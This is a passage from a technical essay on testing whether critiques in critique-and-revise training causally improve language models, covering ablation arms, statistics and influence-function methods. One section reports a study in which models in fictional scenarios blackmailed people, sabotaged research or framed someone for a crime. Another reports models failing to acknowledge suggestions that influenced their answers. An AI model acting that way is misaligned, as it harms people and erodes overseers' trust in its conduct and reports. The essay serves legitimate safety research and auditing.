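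The researchers also read samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. Its critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally more harmless than its first answers. Evidently, the model could write a better answer without an accurate critique. The paper's list of contributions omits this and states only that critiques improve harmlessness compared with direct revision.

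They kept the critiques for their main results partly because critiques "may provide more transparency into the model's reasoning process" and might help models notice subtler harms. The second reason is plausible, but their results weaken the first. If a large model's critique is often wrong about the answer, and its revision scores as well without the critique, a reader learns little from the critique about why the model revised as it did.

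The experiment measured only the preference model's scores for the revisions. The researchers did not report training one model on critiqued revisions and another on direct ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the critiques changed the finished model. It also had no condition with an irrelevant critique, and it scored general harmlessness, not the repair of particular faults. The researchers warn that preference model scores are less well calibrated at high values, where good revisions fall, so the scores may have missed a real difference between large models' critiqued and direct revisions. The number of principles in the constitution had no significant effect on these scores either. Perhaps a general request to be less harmful produces most of the improvement, or perhaps the scores are too coarse to show finer differences.

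Neither of two 2025 replications with small models tested the finding, because neither included revisions made without a critique. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) ran both training stages on Llama 3-8B and reduced the attack success rate from 71% to 42%, while the average conversation quality score fell from 6.05 to 5.46. The trained model also tended to repeat polite closing sentences at the end of its answers. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in many of the final revisions, so in this case the model learned something from the training data that the critiques did not state.

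Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested critique and revision without training. They took four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, suppressed their tendency to refuse, and had them answer 90 harmful prompts, then critique and revise their answers. The two Llama-based models became much less harmful. Gemma and Qwen improved less, often because their critiques missed the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. This suggests that the critique's content matters, but the revision request also told the models to refuse if the question itself was harmful. A model could have followed that instruction without a critique, and only a direct-revision condition would show how much of the improvement came from the instruction.

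Newer evidence from mathematics fits the 2022 pattern. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rework eight attempts at each problem and then take a majority vote. Adding a written critique before each correction raised average accuracy across five benchmarks by 3.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. Most of the improvement came without the critique. On the MATH benchmark, the smaller model scored 29.4% with a plain majority vote, 55.6% with reworking but no critique, and 58.0% with both.

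### How an overall score can miss the repair

A judge who compares whole answers may overlook the one change that the critique asked for. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers to make 2,000 faulty ones. One error removes the condition from a database command, so the command deletes every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then revised the answers, with and without simulated user feedback that explained the fix. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, repaired 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, repaired 80.8% with feedback and 49.2% without according to the results table, but the paper's text gives 77.9% and 42.7%.

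When a stronger model judged Gemini's two revisions as whole answers, however, it preferred the one written without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one written with feedback in 27.2%. By this measure, the feedback looks useless or even harmful. But in the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback repaired the error, the judge chose that revision just 54.6% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models tend to misjudge the same errors they fail to fix without feedback, and that the judge favored changes of style over corrections of substance.

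The preference model in *Constitutional AI* also gave overall scores, so it may have missed some repairs by the large models. But user feedback can contain information the model lacks, whereas in *Constitutional AI* the same model wrote the critique and the revision. A model that misses a fault when revising may well miss it when writing a critique, so it would not be surprising if a large model's own critiques really added little.

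Asking about the specific fault reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. On planted errors, the model that judged repairs agreed well with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On feedback from real conversations, kappa was only 0.24. Gemini appeared to resolve 89% of the real complaints with feedback and 70% without, but those figures deserve much less confidence because agreement was so low. An auditor should check a sample of the model's verdicts by hand.

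In smaller samples from the same experiment, Gemini repaired 89.7% of the errors when told only that the answer was wrong, and 92.8% when told what the problem was. For both models, the generic notice gave about a third of the gain from explaining the fix. The critique's content can matter more in other tasks. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), four models translated English requirements into a formal logic for timed events, and specific feedback beat a generic instruction to try again by 9.6 to 26.5 points.

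### Whether the reviser takes up the critique

The model may also ignore the critique. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to edit answers according to written feedback, using 14,461 answers that people had edited. The model still left about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback named clear improvements. They suspect it learned to copy because human editors keep most of the original words, so copying gets most tokens right. A round of reinforcement learning that penalized unchanged answers stopped the copying.

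The researchers also trained an editing model without the feedback. It scored higher than the comparable model with feedback on a benchmark of easy prompts (67.4 against 64.4) and lower on one of hard prompts (84.5 against 86.4). The human editors did not always follow the feedback, and early in the project they often made changes of their own. Nobody had recorded which comments each editor used, so the researchers had a language model infer this from the editors' summaries of their changes.

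Feedback can be complete and correct and still have little effect. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models retried problems up to ten times with hints from a model that had access to the correct answers. Detailed hints helped far more than "The answer is wrong!", but every model tested still solved fewer problems than it would have if it had used all the feedback. In *Seq@K* (2026), a coding model received a failed test showing the name of the function it had to write, but none of its revisions defined a function with that name. Another model fixed its code after receiving the same feedback. Quoting a mistake may even make a model more likely to repeat it. Small models in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tended to repeat a tool call that had just failed in the transcript, and most of this effect disappeared when the transcript showed a different failed call.

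Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested 19 models with feedback that listed every remaining violation of a writing constraint. After up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4% for a small Qwen model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also took the same draft, asked models to add or cut different numbers of words, and compared each request with the actual change. One Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged for every request they tested between cutting 10 words and adding 20. An auditor can use this design by changing one detail of a critique, such as the rent it mentions, and checking whether the revision changes to match.

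*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a critique's quality from how closely the revision follows it and how much the answer improves. Larger critics wrote better critiques, but the same reviser followed them only slightly more closely, and its answers improved only slightly more on average. Larger revisers followed the same critiques more closely, and their answers improved more. An audit should therefore not infer a critique's influence from how sensible it sounds.

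TAIScore combines these considerations. A judge model reads the prompt, first answer, critique and revision, and assesses whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the revision follows it and whether that aspect improves. This can expose critiques that the reviser ignored, but it can't show that the critique caused the change. In the invented bakery test, 12 of the 20 revisions written without the critique mention the rent. Each of those 12 would appear to follow the critique if the two were read together.

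### Asking the model what it relied on

Asking the reviser whether it used the critique would take much less work. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested such statements on questions that came with a suggested answer. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present, but in at most one of four attempts without it. If the model gave that answer in three or four of the attempts without the suggestion, they counted it as not influential. They excluded cases with two.

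Eleven frontier models had balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.66. Balanced accuracy averages accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, so guessing scores 0.50. Nine of the models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that made no difference.

Scores improved considerably when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned models on the models' own answers, with the final statement corrected to match the result of the removal test. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86. But training on user suggestions alone lowered the model's score for recognizing when it had relied on a tool's output from 0.72 to 0.53. The study did not include critiques, and most of its questions had short factual answers, so a model trained this way might not report accurately on critiques.

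The correct labels for this training also come from re-running the model without the information. Zhou and colleagues advise that in high-stakes settings such statements should complement re-running, not replace it. Four attempts would be too few for an entry like the bakery one, where the model finds the fault 60% of the time unaided. For a revision that mentions the rent, their rule would call the critique influential about 18% of the time, not influential 48% of the time, and leave it unclassified otherwise. A yes-or-no statement from the model would also describe this case poorly, because the critique raises the chance of a repair from 60% to 95%.

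## Retraining with critiques removed, swapped or made generic

A critique can change a revision without changing the trained model. To find out whether it changed the model, an auditor has to retrain on an altered log and compare the finished models. This is the strongest test of a causal claim about critiques because it produces the models the claim is about, but the conclusions it supports depend on how the auditor altered the log.

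### Versions of the log

An arm is one version of the training data together with all the runs that use it. An audit of the bakery log needs at least four arms, which match the four conditions of the resampling test: the original critiques, no critiques, critiques moved from unrelated entries, and one generic sentence repeated 20,000 times. The auditor also needs an arm trained on the first answers to learn whether rewriting helped.

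Suppose the models praise 10% of unsound plans with the original critiques, 14% with the generic sentence, 16% with no critiques, 17% with irrelevant critiques and 30% with first answers only.

| Comparison | Invented difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| First answers and revisions without critiques | 30% − 16% = 14 points | The effect of rewriting alone |
| No critique and generic critique | 16% − 14% = 2 points | The effect of adding a critique with no specific content |
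| Generic and original critiques | 14% − 10% = 4 points | The effect of the critiques' specific content |
| Irrelevant and original critiques | 17% − 10% = 7 points | The effect of the content plus any harm from mismatched critiques |

The first three differences add up to the full 20 points. In this example, the developers could truthfully report that critique and revision cut flattery by two thirds, even though only a fifth of that reduction depended on specific remarks like the one about rent and savings.

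The auditor also has to decide whether to keep the recorded revisions or generate new ones for each arm. If the developers trained only on revisions, keeping them means the test can't measure the critiques' effect, because every arm that trains on revisions would use the same data. If the critique was also in the model's context during training, keeping the revisions isolates the critique's effect through that context, while generating new ones also captures its effect through the revisions. Where the critique led to a score, the judge has to generate a new score from the substituted critique.

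Dropping entries is a poor substitute for changing critiques, because it changes the prompts too. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained models on sets of 25,000 examples that differed in how many of the first answers were correct. Average accuracy was 36.8% when all the critiques were negative, 38.6% when all were positive, and 39.9% with an even mix. But the student had failed the problems with negative critiques and solved those with positive ones, so the differences in accuracy may come from the problems rather than the critiques.

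The arms need adapting when the critique itself is the training target, as in Critique Fine-Tuning. A model trained on one generic sentence would learn to repeat it, making the comparison unfair. Wang and colleagues instead varied which model wrote the critiques. One of their models averaged 57.1% on six mathematics benchmarks after training on critiques by GPT-4o, 52.0% with critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini, and 40.4% with ordinary training on verified answers. Better critiques therefore helped, but about 70% of the gain over ordinary training remained with the weaker critic. They had no arm with mismatched critiques, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from critiques that fit the answers and how much from practice at writing this kind of text.

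### Critique-Guided Distillation

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues came closest to the full design. For about 10,000 problems, they kept the student's first answers and the teacher's refined answers fixed and changed only the critique in the student's context. The student saw the original critique, a real critique of an unrelated problem, or the sentence "The answer is incorrect. Please review and provide a corrected solution."

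The table shows accuracy averaged over three seeds, with the equivalent number of solved problems in parentheses. The last column gives the student's accuracy before this training.

| Benchmark | Relevant critique | Generic sentence | Irrelevant critique | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500 problems) | 55.5% (277.5) | 54.0% (270) | 53.3% (266.5) | 50.6% (253) |
| AMC23 (40 problems) | 31.7% (12.7) | 26.7% (10.7) | 18.3% (7.3) | 22.5% (9) |
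| AIME24 (30 problems) | 12.2% (3.7) | 7.8% (2.3) | 6.7% (2) | 3.3% (1) |

On the two competition benchmarks, AMC23 and AIME24, the gaps amount to a few problems. If each model answered each problem once, each run's score can be calculated from the published averages and spreads. On AMC23, the three runs with relevant critiques solved 13, 13 and 12 problems, and the three with the generic sentence solved 11, 11 and 10. On AIME24, the runs with relevant critiques solved 4, 4 and 3, and those with the generic sentence solved 3, 2 and 2.

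We can use the variation between seeds to calculate 95% confidence intervals for the advantage of relevant critiques over the generic sentence. The intervals are about 0.3 to 2.7 points on MATH-500, 1.7 to 8.3 on AMC23 and 0.1 to 8.8 on AIME24. All three exclude zero, though three runs per arm are very few. The AIME24 interval does so only narrowly, and would include zero if one of the runs with relevant critiques had solved one fewer problem.

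Training on irrelevant critiques clearly did harm on AMC23, where the students solved fewer problems than before training. On the other two benchmarks, irrelevant critiques did worse than the generic sentence, but the difference could easily be noise. An auditor who compared only relevant and irrelevant critiques on AMC23 would find a 13-point gap, but 8 of those points come from the harm done by irrelevant critiques.

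Seed variation is only part of the uncertainty. More runs on the same 40 AMC23 problems would measure the gap on those problems more precisely but wouldn't show whether it holds on others. If the model trained on relevant critiques solved two problems the other model missed, and missed none the other solved, that would be like two coin tosses landing the same way, which happens half the time. MATH-500 has more problems but a smaller gap. If the two models disagreed on 50 of its problems, the split would be about 29 to 21, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. All three benchmarks do favor relevant critiques, which is some evidence that relevance matters. On GSM8K, an easier benchmark, all three arms scored between 85.5% and 85.7%, but the student had scored 85.3% before training and had little room to improve.

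Kapusuzoglu and colleagues conclude that the specificity and relevance of the critiques directly drive the gains. To see how much of the gain needs neither, we can calculate

share kept = (generic − before training) / (relevant − before training)

This gives 69% on MATH-500, 45% on AMC23 and 50% on AIME24. These shares are valid only if the researchers tested all the models in the same way. The scores before training come from another part of the paper, and its account of the critique swap doesn't specify the decoding method, which determines how each next token is selected. The settings probably match, because the paper compares the swap's GSM8K results with the same model's earlier score, and the whole-number counts are consistent with greedy decoding (always selecting the most probable token), which the researchers used to get the 3.3% on AIME24. The shares are still rough, because if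 the student had solved ten AMC23 problems before training instead of nine, the AMC23 share would be 25% instead of 45%.

The rest of the gain isn't free of the critiques' content either, because the teacher wrote the refined answers after reading the original critiques, and all three arms trained on those answers. The swap removed that content from the student's context but not from the targets. To remove it from both, the experimenters would have to give the teacher the generic sentence and have it write new refined answers. Even the generic sentence contains a verdict, which would be false wherever the first answer was correct.

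In another comparison, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues removed the critique from the context and again kept the refined answers. They report a drop of up to 114% on AMC23. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure is probably the relative increase from 17.5% without critiques to the main model's 37.5% with them. If so, the model without critiques did worse than both the student before training (22.5%) and a student trained on the teacher's answers to plain prompts (27.5%). Part of the gap would then reflect harm from training with a flawed answer in the context and nothing to mark it as flawed.

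### CriticOPD

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* tests its method, CriticOPD, with many more answers per problem. Feedback containing both a critique and the reference answer guides the student's rewrite and the teacher's scoring. Over three seeds, the larger of the two main students averaged 54.65% on six mathematics benchmarks with CriticOPD, compared with 50.08% with ordinary distillation.

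The researchers then changed the feedback, using one seed for each version. With that seed, ordinary distillation scored 50.18%.

| Feedback | With the reference answer | Without the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | 54.57% | 53.72% |
| No critique | 48.67% | 53.11% (generic sentence) |

Removing the critique and keeping the answer lowers the score by 5.90 points, which is more than the method's gain over ordinary distillation. The critique shouldn't get credit for all of that difference, because a student that saw only the answer did worse than one trained with ordinary distillation. The researchers suspect that it learned to state answers without deriving them. Much of the drop therefore reflects the harm done by showing the answer alone, which the critique prevents.

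Replacing both the critique and the answer with "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it" lowers performance by 1.46 points. Of these, 0.85 come from losing the answer and 0.61 from losing the critique's content. The researchers warn that differences below about half a point are comparable to seed variation, so a 0.61-point difference between two single runs is weak evidence that the critique's content matters.

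The researchers later repeated the generic arm with three seeds, and it scored 1.78 points below the full method. So the critique and the answer together matter, but the generic sentence kept 61% of the gain over ordinary distillation. This result depends on the limit on answer length. When the researchers counted answers of more than about 16,000 tokens as wrong, the generic arm scored 50.86% and the full method 50.32%. The advantage of specific feedback appeared only with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

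The generic arm also seems to have kept some of the critic's findings. According to the paper's appendix, every version uses the same critic, and the generic version changes only the feedback text. If so, the critic still chose which solutions the student would rewrite and where each rewrite began, which was just after the paragraph containing the last error. Telling a student to check its reasoning at that point reveals roughly where the mistake is. The 61% is then the share of the gain that doesn't require explaining the error, though some of it may still require a critic to find the error. An arm with random starting points would show how much of the gain depends on locating the error.

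Another experiment in the paper varied how many errors the feedback listed. The average rose from 51.56% with one error to 53.72% with all of them, but listing more errors also changed the starting point, so this experiment doesn't separate the two effects either.

In reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues compared text feedback with a signal that showed only whether the answer was correct. When they trained the model on its own revisions, the correctness signal performed worse than text, and they conclude that detailed text is critical. Without this training, neither kind of feedback had much influence on the model's first answers, so the content of feedback can matter only if the training method transfers it to the model.

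### Teaching Claude Why

The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* concern conduct, which is closer to the bakery case than mathematics is. Kutasov and colleagues tested models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations, filtered to those in which the assistant behaved well, reduced misconduct modestly, from 22% to 15%.

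To make the set that lowered the rate to about 3%, they added instructions to the prompt when generating the responses, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training and again kept only transcripts with good conduct. The assistant behaved well in both sets, so its choices alone can't explain the difference. Some of the comparisons gave similar results when every set had exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples is also an unlikely explanation.

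Kutasov and colleagues attribute the improvement to the ethical reasoning that the instructions brought out in the responses. This is plausible, but the instructions may also have changed other things, such as tone or thoroughness. To test this, a content swap would keep each decision but replace the reasons with equally long text about something else. A log of the final transcripts would omit the deleted instructions, even though they shaped all the training data.

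Skipping the review-and-rewrite step for the dataset of advice on ethical dilemmas had the paper's largest effect, raising the rate from about 1% to 19%. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, which was within the error bars.

In the published pipeline, Claude reviews and rewrites each response in a single step, without writing a separate critique. Skipping that step compares first drafts with revisions, like the first row of the table of invented results, and does not test whether a written critique would help. Claude had already written the first drafts with instructions based on the constitution, which suggests that the second pass did more than expose it to those principles. To isolate the effect of a critique, the researchers would have to keep the rewriting in every arm and vary what comes before it: a written critique, an irrelevant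 one, or only a request to improve the response.

The paper also discusses three hypotheses about where the blackmail came from. Training meant to produce good behavior may have accidentally rewarded misconduct. Training for other abilities may have generalized badly. Or safety training may have left a gap, because it consisted mostly of chats and hardly covered models that act through tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model may then have fallen back on patterns from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

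Kutasov and colleagues think the gap is largely responsible. Misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced it. These findings support their view, but the stories could have reduced misconduct even if the gap did not cause it. Misconduct also declined during further reinforcement learning, which they take as evidence against the other two hypotheses. But that run used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it gives little evidence about training for other abilities. Retraining without the suspected data would be a better test. If the gap is the right explanation, an auditor will not find a harmful entry in the log, because the cause is training that the developers never did.

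### How the 2022 finding fits

*Constitutional AI* (2022) removed the critiques but kept the rewriting, and found that large models revised about as well without them. This need not conflict with the later results from Kutasov and colleagues, who removed the rewriting. A model may need a second draft to produce good training text without needing a written critique to write that draft.

The critics in the mathematics experiments had an advantage over the models they critiqued, whereas the model in *Constitutional AI* critiqued its own work. In Critique-Guided Distillation, the teacher had 70 billion parameters and the student 8 billion, and in CriticOPD the critic had the reference answer. In both of these newer methods, the critique also affects training through a model's context. Even so, replacing the critique with a generic sentence kept roughly half or more of the gain in most of these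 comparisons. The most likely explanation for all these results is that a critique's wording matters most when the critique contains information the reviser lacks and the training method can use it.

### Choosing seeds and test prompts

Before running the other arms, the auditor should repeat the original training several times to measure how much results vary between seeds. Each repeated run, in any arm, should redo every random step, including writing new revisions if the arm needs them. If all the runs in an arm share one set of revisions, the comparison won't account for the chance that the set was unusually good or bad.

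The standard error of the difference between two arms is roughly

SE = √(2s²/n + d²/m)

where n is the number of runs in each arm, m is the number of test prompts, s is the standard deviation between runs of the same arm, and d is how much the difference between the arms varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose s is 3 points and d is 40 points. With 7 runs per arm and 100 prompts, the standard error is 4.3 points. Ten times as many runs would lower it only to 4.0, while four times as many prompts would lower it to 2.6. Adding test prompts is usually far cheaper than adding training runs.

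With enough prompts, the number of runs per arm that gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the usual 5% threshold is about

n = 16 · (s/δ)²

If s is 3, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 6 runs per arm, or 7 after a correction for small samples. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 36 runs per arm. The gap between original and generic critiques is probably smaller than the effect of the whole critique stage, so those two arms should get the most runs. An auditor who wants to conclude that the critiques' content made no difference should choose a margin beforehand, such as 3 points, and check that the whole confidence interval lies within it.

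The rule for when to stop training can also favor one arm. In CriticOPD's single-seed comparisons, training ran for 40 steps with every version of the feedback, and 40 was the number that worked best for the full method. A version that needs more steps would look worse than it is. Choosing the stopping point separately for each arm, by the same rule and on problems outside the final test, is fairer.

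### Smaller runs and how they mislead

This kind of test is practical for small models. A run of Critique-Guided Distillation on 100,000 examples takes about 8 GPU-hours, so four arms with seven runs each would take 224. Generating the critiques and refined answers takes about 40 more GPU-hours per dataset, which would bring the total to 1,344 if every run had its own dataset. For the largest models, nobody is likely to do 28 full training runs, so the auditor has to rely on a proxy: a smaller model, a sample of the log, or a training method that needs less compute.

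Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments with fine-tuning because it is faster than reinforcement learning. They report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, but acknowledge having no systematic evidence about how their methods scale. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues swapped critiques on about a tenth of their training data and expect the pattern to hold for the rest, arguing that the mechanism does not depend on the amount of data. They didn't test this, and with more examples the student might learn from the refined answers alone what the critiques had pointed out. A larger dataset can also improve results so much that any further improvement would be small. When Kutasov and colleagues increased their training data from about 30 million to 85 million tokens, misconduct fell from about 3% to 1%, so no other version could have beaten that by more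 than about one percentage point.

Using a smaller model is riskier. In *Constitutional AI*, critiques noticeably helped only the small models, so a test on a small proxy would have wrongly suggested that they noticeably helped the large ones too. Models of similar size can differ as well. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues propose a way to predict, with little compute, how much a model will gain from their method: measuring how far a critique in the context shrinks the gradient before training. Of the three models they report, Mixtral's gradient shrank the most (31.0%), but Llama, whose gradient shrank by only 14.6%, gained slightly more from the training (5.6 points against 5.2).

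An auditor can guard against some of this by first checking that the proxy flatters people about bad plans before training and does so less afterwards. Otherwise, there is no change to explain. The auditor should then compare the original and generic arms in proxies of at least two sizes and, if possible, check the result with one pair of full-sized runs. If the effect of the critiques' content falls from 8 points in a model with 1 billion parameters to 3 points in one with 8 billion, the auditor has no good reason to attribute a change in a much larger model to that content.

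## Estimating the influence of single log entries

The auditor credited critique 4,127 alone, and retraining can hardly test that. Deleting one of 20,000 entries probably changes the share of unsound plans the model praises by very little. If the true effect is 0.01 percentage points and runs differ by 3 points, the comparison needs 1.44 million runs on each side, by the formula n = 16 · (s/δ)². The practical alternative is to estimate the effect from gradients with an influence function. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted this tool from robust statistics to modern machine learning.

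### Deriving the influence function

Instead of deleting an entry, we can give it slightly more or less weight and calculate how fast the model changes. Suppose the log has n entries and training finds the weights that minimize the average loss. We add a small extra weight ε to the loss of one entry z:

θ(ε) = the weights that minimize (1/n) Σ L(z(i), θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original model. At ε = −1/n the extra term cancels the entry's share of the average, which removes the entry. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small ε

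(1/n) Σ ∇L(z(i), θ(ε)) + ε · ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. If f(θ) is the behavior we measure, the chain rule multiplies this by the gradient of f. Removing the entry changes ε by −1/n, so

f(without z) − f(with z) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

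The last factor, ∇L(z, θ), is the gradient of the entry's own loss at the end of training. If the trained model gives the revision a high probability, this gradient is close to zero, and the formula predicts that deleting the entry would change little.

The inverse Hessian converts that gradient into a change in the weights. The same gradient moves the weights much further in directions where the average loss is flat than in directions where it curves steeply, where a large move would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

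The gradient of the behavior, ∇f, shows which changes to the weights affect that behavior. A log entry can change the weights a lot and still have no influence on flattery if the change only affects how the model formats lists.

Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to a training example, which has the opposite sign to the effect of removing it. An auditor who mixes up the two conventions will mistake the most helpful entries for the most harmful ones.

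### Fitting a mean

A model with one parameter shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the data are 1, 1, 1 and 5, and the loss on each value y is ½(θ − y)². The θ that minimizes the total loss is the mean, 2, and we want to know how much it depends on the 5.

The loss gradient for the 5 is θ − 5 = −3. The second derivative of the average loss is 1, so H⁻¹ is also 1. The behavior is θ itself, so ∇f = 1. The estimated effect of removing the 5 is

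(1/4) · 1 · 1 · (−3) = −0.75

The mean of the remaining values is 1, so the true shift is −1. The estimate of −0.75 is too small in magnitude because the 5 contributed a quarter of the curvature, and the formula still counts that contribution after the 5 is removed. Dividing −0.75 by the remaining three quarters gives exactly −1.

When we fit a mean, the formula always underestimates the effect of removing data by the fraction of the data we remove. For one entry in 20,000, the estimate is 0.005% too small. This error hardly matters for a critique log. The serious problems come from applying the formula to neural networks.

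### What the estimate means for a neural network

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that there is only one. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, because developers stop training early and many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or it may have negative eigenvalues.

The standard repair replaces H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature, and the damping λ adds a little curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible, but it also changes what the researcher is estimating. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, adopt the reinterpretation that *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) proposed. On this view,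 the damped estimate approximates the proximal Bregman response function, which gives the weights that minimize

(1/n) Σ D(i) + ε · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ(s)‖²

Here θ(s) denotes the finished model's weights, and D(i) measures how much the new model's output on entry i differs from the finished model's. When ε is negative, we adjust the finished model to do worse on one entry while keeping its weights and other outputs close to the originals.

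A damped influence score estimates the effect of adjusting the trained model, which is more like editing a model than retraining it. The adjustment starts from where training ended, whereas retraining without entry 4,127 could change how the model develops from an early step. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss large reorganizations of a network during training. An auditor who reports a damped influence score as "what would have happened without this entry" therefore claims more than the calculation estimates.

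### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. No computer can store it, let alone invert it. Koh and Liang avoided storing it by using an iterative method that only needs products of the Hessian with a vector, but this can take thousands of steps for each behavior. Researchers have since developed many approximations that require less computation.

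**Gradient similarity** replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product of the training and test gradients. It therefore ignores how a parameter change would affect the loss on the other training data. When Koh and Liang used it on a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test image of a 7, although many hurt.

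**TracIn**, from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, adds up such products over the course of training. One step on entry z moves the weights by −η∇L(z), so it changes the behavior by about −η∇fᵀ∇L(z). The total over all the steps that used z is

−Σ η(t) · ∇f(θ(t))ᵀ ∇L(z, θ(t))

In practice, Pruthi and colleagues use a few saved checkpoints instead of every step, and only some of the layers. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the ideal version also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which is unrealistic. More importantly, TracIn holds the training set fixed and credits each entry with the change that occurred when the program used it, so it does not estimate the effect of removing an entry. If an early entry taught the model to stop flattering people and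 later entries would have done the same, TracIn credits the early one even though its leave-one-out effect is near zero. The score can be useful in a case of preemption like this, as long as the auditor doesn't report it as a counterfactual.

**TRAK** (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as if it were linear in its weights near the end of training, which turns the problem into logistic regression. It compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the products between gradients. It then applies a standard leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data, and sets small scores to zero. The formula normally includes a correction like the division by three quarters that fixed the mean, but Park and colleagues dropped it because it made little difference. TRAK depends on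 the linear approximation and requires several trained models.

**TrackStar** also compresses the gradients, and it estimates curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together. These gradients are computed on the actual training text and track the true curvature only loosely. TrackStar also rescales every gradient to the same length, so the scores can rank entries but can't predict an effect in percentage points. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) used the same rescaling to trace facts to Wikipedia sentences. With another method, K-FAC, 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The paper attributes this to the rescaling, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

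**K-FAC** approximates the Gauss–Newton matrix layer by layer, ignoring interactions between layers. Within a layer, it assumes the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a matrix of about 280 trillion numbers with two matrices of about 17 million each. **EK-FAC** keeps the main directions that K-FAC finds and remeasures the curvature along each, which corrects part of the error from the independence assumption.

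**Unrolled methods** follow the actual sequence of training steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the estimate for removing entry z from step s alone:

η(s) · ∇f(θ(T))ᵀ · [product of (I − η(t)H(t)) over the later steps t] · ∇L(z, θ(s))

The product in brackets describes how later training steps alter the change. With one weight, a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each later step multiplies the change by 0.9, so about 12% of it remains after 20 steps. TracIn omits this product. SOURCE reduces the computation it requires by dividing training into a few segments and treating the curvature as roughly constant within each one. Most earlier unrolled methods assume plain gradient descent even when developers used AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, whose updates also depend on past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived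 a version for AdamW.

**MAGIC** computes the derivative of the finished model's behavior with respect to every entry's weight, without approximating the curvature. It uses an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that works backwards through the recorded training steps. For each behavior, Ilyas and Engstrom needed three to five times as much compute as training the model takes. One calculation covers every entry, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that it can also predict the effect of removing any subset. If training took 8 GPU-hours, the auditor could score the whole log for flattery in about 24 to 40 GPU-hours.

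MAGIC is attractive for audits with a single, well-defined measure, but it requires the original data order and starting weights. Small changes in the data must also affect the result smoothly, which standard training doesn't guarantee. Over long training runs, the derivative can grow too large to compute, as *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found with an 86-million-parameter model. Each estimate applies to one seed, so estimating the average effect means repeating the calculation for several seeds.

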